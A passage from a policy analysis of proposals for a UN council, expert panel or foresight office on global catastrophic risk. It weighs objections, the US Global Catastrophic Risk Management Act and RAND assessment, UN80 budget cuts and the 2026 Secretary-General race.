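| Council for global resilience, set up by the General Assembly | Debate risks, request reports and recommend action | It could not bind states or specialised agencies |
| The same council, set up by amending the UN Charter | Whatever the amendment allowed, including binding decisions | All five permanent members of the Security Council would have to ratify it |
| Expert panel on the model of the climate panel | Assess research and compare hazards | It could not inspect anything or give orders |
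| Foresight office or envoy | Look for new dangers, run exercises and advise the Secretary-General | It could not require governments to respond |

Several versions of a proposal for a UN council on catastrophic risk have circulated. Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2021* (2021) lists a Global Resilience Council among the ideas the foundation wanted to explore, along with a Global Environment Agency that could make independent decisions. The General Assembly could create a council by resolution, as it did with the Human Rights Council in 2006, but could not give it more authority over states than the Assembly has. A Charter amendment could, but governments have not amended the Charter since the early 1970s.

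Day doubts that a council is politically possible, given how contentious even the emergency platform was. He also objects that resilience can preserve the wrong things. Governments rescued large banks in 2008 and made the financial system more resilient, but in his view they also preserved its inequality and its investment in fossil fuels. A council that measured success by how quickly the world returned to normal might overlook dangers that existed before the crisis.

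**An expert panel** is the most popular idea. Day heard some version of "we need an IPCC for existential risks" throughout two years of consultations. The IPCC, the UN's climate science panel, works in cycles of several years. Its findings carry political weight because governments approve the summaries and can't easily reject them afterwards.

The IPCC's method suits climate change better than a new technology. Day himself complains that governments expect decades of evidence before they act, and that the world can't wait that long for agreement on AI or the next deadly pathogen. A panel that copied the IPCC closely would build this delay into its procedure.

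The UN has separate panels on AI and on the effects of nuclear war, but neither has a mandate to examine whether AI makes nuclear war more likely. A common panel could examine that question, though governments would probably exclude military subjects from its work, as they did with the AI panel.

A foresight office would be the easiest to create, but governments have repeatedly resisted giving future generations a representative at the UN. At the Rio+20 conference in 2012, they did not agree to create an ombudsman for future generations under the Secretary-General, and in 2024 they declined to create a special envoy.

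Day points to Wales as an example of success. The Welsh commissioner for future generations can review how public bodies take account of long-term needs and can make recommendations to them. A public body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or finds another way to reach the same goal. A UN envoy would have no such power over governments. Member states could come closer to the Welsh model by promising to answer the envoy's recommendations in writing within a fixed time.

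In *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, Rockström and colleagues go further and call for institutions that can "sense early warnings, act before certainty". Acting before certainty requires authority as well as foresight. An office could warn of a growing danger, but a government, an agency or the Security Council would still have to decide how to respond.

Day wants governments to look beyond small-scale reform. His suggestions include legal rights for future generations and a joint scientific project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. He also proposes a more modest "gap report" that would compare the largest risks with the world's readiness for them. He takes the idea from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which each year compares countries' climate pledges with the emissions cuts they need to make. That comparison works because both are measured in tonnes of greenhouse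 gas. Catastrophic risks have no common unit, and an overall score would have the same faults as the UN survey's rankings. A useful gap report would measure each hazard separately. It could list how many months of grain the world has in stock, how many states declare their biological laboratories, and how many large transformers have a spare.

### Would separate institutions do better?

Together First provides the best argument against a central body. Daws found no single system of global governance to reform or replace. The Security Council can order sanctions, trade disputes go to arbitration, and most work on climate change relies on voluntary promises. He also saw different remedies for different risks. On climate change, he thought the main problem was a lack of ambition and that a new framework would be counterproductive. On weapons of mass destruction, he expected progress from confidence-building,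 deals among small groups of states and better verification. New technology had no comprehensive framework.

He also warned that cooperation was getting worse, so if governments scrapped an existing institution, its replacement would attract less support and would probably be weaker. This is a strong objection to any plan that takes powers away from existing bodies. It has become stronger since 2019, because the United States has left the World Health Organization and New START has expired without a successor.

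The objection has less force against a small office that leaves existing bodies alone. Daws praised the Sendai Framework for concentrating on measures that help against many disasters. He also thought that the UN's strategic planning and early warning units had historically been among its most dynamic parts. His study therefore supports part of the case for common foresight, even though he opposed a central authority.

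Duplication is a related danger. Day compares global governance to a Rube Goldberg machine, an absurdly complicated device for a simple task, because each crisis adds another layer of coordination. UNEP is supposed to coordinate the many environmental agreements, but Rhodes and Kemp found that it has often struggled to do so because it is short of resources. A new risk office with a broad title and a small budget could easily struggle for the same reason.

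The UN also publishes many reports that few people read. A 2025 review counted about 1,100 reports from the Secretariat, the UN's central staff, in a single year, and found that one in five had fewer than 1,000 downloads. A new report on catastrophic risk would be worth the effort only if governments had to respond to it. The UN could limit duplication by assigning it to an existing team and ending some overlapping reports.

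### Whose priorities would it serve?

Many developing countries worry that large but uncertain future dangers will draw money and attention away from problems their people have now. Campaign figures from Rebeca Grynspan, a Costa Rican economist running for Secretary-General, show why. According to the *Policy Profile* by 1 for 8 Billion, which campaigns for a more open selection process, she says that only 18 per cent of the UN's development goals are on track and that 3.4 billion people live in countries that spend more on servicing debt than on essential services.

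Day writes that Western academics dominate research on catastrophic risk and that believers in technological utopia strongly influence it. He argues that most people want to avoid a nuclear war but don't necessarily share these researchers' idea of a good future. A UN body that took its agenda from this research could spend more time on distant scenarios than poorer member states would choose.

An office would cost little directly. Twenty staff at an assumed $250,000 each would cost $5 million a year, or about 0.15 per cent of the UN's regular budget for 2026. The more serious concern is that it could draw attention and aid away from current needs, because a donor could relabel money for clinics as money for pandemic preparedness. Some measures meet current needs and also prepare for catastrophes. A laboratory that can identify Ebola, for example, is useful every year. Countries that import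 their food would also be among the first to suffer if a distant war ruined harvests. An office could reduce the conflict between current needs and preparedness by prioritising measures that serve both and giving poorer countries a large say in its programme.

Another worry is that treating catastrophe as a security matter gives more influence to the Security Council and its five permanent members. In December 2021 Ireland and Niger proposed a Council resolution on climate change as a risk to peace. Twelve of the fifteen members voted for it, but Russia vetoed it. India also voted against, arguing that the subject belonged in the climate convention, where all countries take part.

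Together First recalls that the 2004 High-level Panel envisaged the Security Council working with the World Health Organization to enforce quarantines and "cordon operations". Another worry, then, is that a country might delay reporting an outbreak if doing so could lead to foreign enforcement.

Developing countries are divided on this. More than 100 states sponsored the 2021 resolution, including many that climate change threatens directly, and some small islands would welcome the Council's attention. A common mandate could avoid most of the problem if it belonged to the General Assembly and had no enforcement powers. But such a body could not force a nuclear power or a large polluter to comply, so reformers would have to accept a weaker body in return for wider trust.

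Day also warns about the concentration of power. Governments that declare an emergency often suspend ordinary decision-making, and he argues that diverse groups manage long-term risks better than a few leaders or experts. Some of his evidence comes from studies of how groups solve problems, and it may not apply to a crisis in which leaders have only hours to decide. It applies better to an office whose job is to notice unfamiliar dangers, because people from different countries and professions are likely to notice different things.

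### The United States as a partial test

The United States has tried putting catastrophic risks in one category. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of a larger defence law. It required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the risks for the next thirty years and to repeat the assessment every ten years. The law covers severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and threats from emerging technology.

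Congress also required officials to add a strategy for providing food, water, shelter, health care and other basic needs after a catastrophe to the government's emergency plans, and to test it in an exercise. A common category is most useful for this kind of planning, which does not depend on the cause of the catastrophe. NASA tracks asteroids and the US Geological Survey monitors volcanoes, but neither is responsible for feeding the country after several failed harvests.

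RAND, an American research organisation, published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Willis and colleagues examined the six hazards together, using AI to represent emerging technology. They concluded that the overall risk had grown in recent years and would probably keep growing in the coming decade, mainly because of human activity. They also identified factors that affect several of the hazards, including the pace of technological change and the quality of international cooperation. They treated AI partly as something that could worsen other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, a link that separate studies of each hazard might have missed.

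Grouping the risks in one category was less helpful where the evidence was poor. Scientists can estimate the frequency of asteroid impacts from craters and telescope surveys, but they have no comparable record for AI. Willis and colleagues recommended more research to reduce such uncertainty, plans that allow for whatever remains, and more cooperation with other countries.

The law created no new agency, and its practical effects are hard to see. A new administration took office less than three months after RAND published the assessment. In March 2025 President Trump ordered a shift of responsibility for emergency preparedness towards state and local governments. He also ordered a national risk register, but for dangers to infrastructure rather than global catastrophes. It is unconfirmed whether FEMA completed or tested the strategy for basic needs.

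This is only a partial test, because it covers one country and a few years. It suggests that a legal duty can produce a comparison nobody would otherwise have made, but that carrying out the recommendations depends on whoever holds office next. Recommendations would be harder to carry out at the UN, because the Secretary-General cannot give orders to governments as the US government can to its own agencies.

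### The cash crisis and UN80

The UN is cutting staff, which makes any new office harder to create. António Guterres started a reform programme called UN80 in March 2025 to reduce costs and improve efficiency, as allAfrica reported. The General Assembly then approved a regular budget of $3.45 billion for 2026, down from $3.72 billion the year before. The UN abolished about 2,900 posts, roughly a fifth of those the budget had funded.

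The shortage of cash is worse than these figures show, because the UN can't spend contributions that members haven't paid. At the end of 2025 members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion, with the United States owing most of it. In January 2026 Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" and said the money could run out by July. The UN's own rules made the shortage worse by requiring it to credit members for unspent funds at the end of a budget period, even when the funds were unspent only because members had never paid them.

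Under UN80, Guterres also proposed merging the UN's population agency with UN Women, merging its development programme with its project services office, and closing the joint programme on HIV/AIDS. Neither merger was mainly about catastrophic risk. The overall figures do not show how many foresight or risk staff lost their jobs, so they cannot be used to work out the effect on that work.

Such staff are probably more exposed to cuts than most. Together First gives two reasons why governments have been reluctant to pay for analysis at the UN. Analysis, unlike vaccinating children, produces no immediate result that governments can show taxpayers, and an organisation that can do its own analysis can use it to criticise governments for breaking their promises. UNDRR also depends mostly on voluntary contributions, which donors can cut without a vote in the General Assembly.

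The reorganisation makes it easier than usual to give an existing team the task of comparing catastrophic risks, because departments are already rewriting job descriptions and combining teams. The team would still need a formal mandate. Without one, its work could disappear in the next round of cuts.

### The next Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs the Council's usual nine votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives the results of the secret ballot on 30 November.

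| Candidate | In favour | Against | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan (Costa Rica) | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh (United Arab Emirates) | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett (Guyana) | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi (Argentina) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan, who has led the UN's trade and development body, has said the most about institutional reform. 1 for 8 Billion reports that she would build on UN80 but thinks cuts alone are not enough, and that she wants a lasting solution to the UN's financial problems. In her vision statement, she mentions early warning based on data and the use of AI to analyse risks. But her top priority is peacemaking, and she regards human rights violations as the most reliable early sign of conflict. A system built around that idea would give little warning of an eruption or a laboratory accident.

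She has also promised to strengthen mediation by reorganising the Secretary-General's executive office on her first day. Guterres and his predecessors kept a strategic planning unit in that office, so the change could also strengthen or weaken foresight.

Rodrigues-Birkett connects foresight more directly with the Secretary-General's powers. In a statement published by CIRSD, a research centre in Belgrade, she calls for "anticipatory decision making and foresight" so that the Secretary-General can bring threats to the Security Council early. Her proposal also leans towards conflict, since that power covers only threats to peace. Guyana Inquirer's *Ambassador Rodrigues-Birkett pitches stronger, more agile UN* reports that she supports the aims of UN80. Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, knows the risk of nuclear catastrophe better than any of his rivals. In *Renewing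 the Promise* (2025), he writes that the UN's "effectiveness must be renewed".

None of these statements promises a common mandate for catastrophic risk. A new Secretary-General could start without one by asking existing staff to compare the hazards and report within a year. The General Assembly would have to fund any new posts.

Even this could be delayed if the Security Council does not agree on a successor to Guterres before his term ends. The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026) reports that officials were drafting plans that included an acting chief or an extension of Guterres's term. A caretaker would have little authority to reorganise the UN's work on risk and would probably concentrate on keeping the organisation running.
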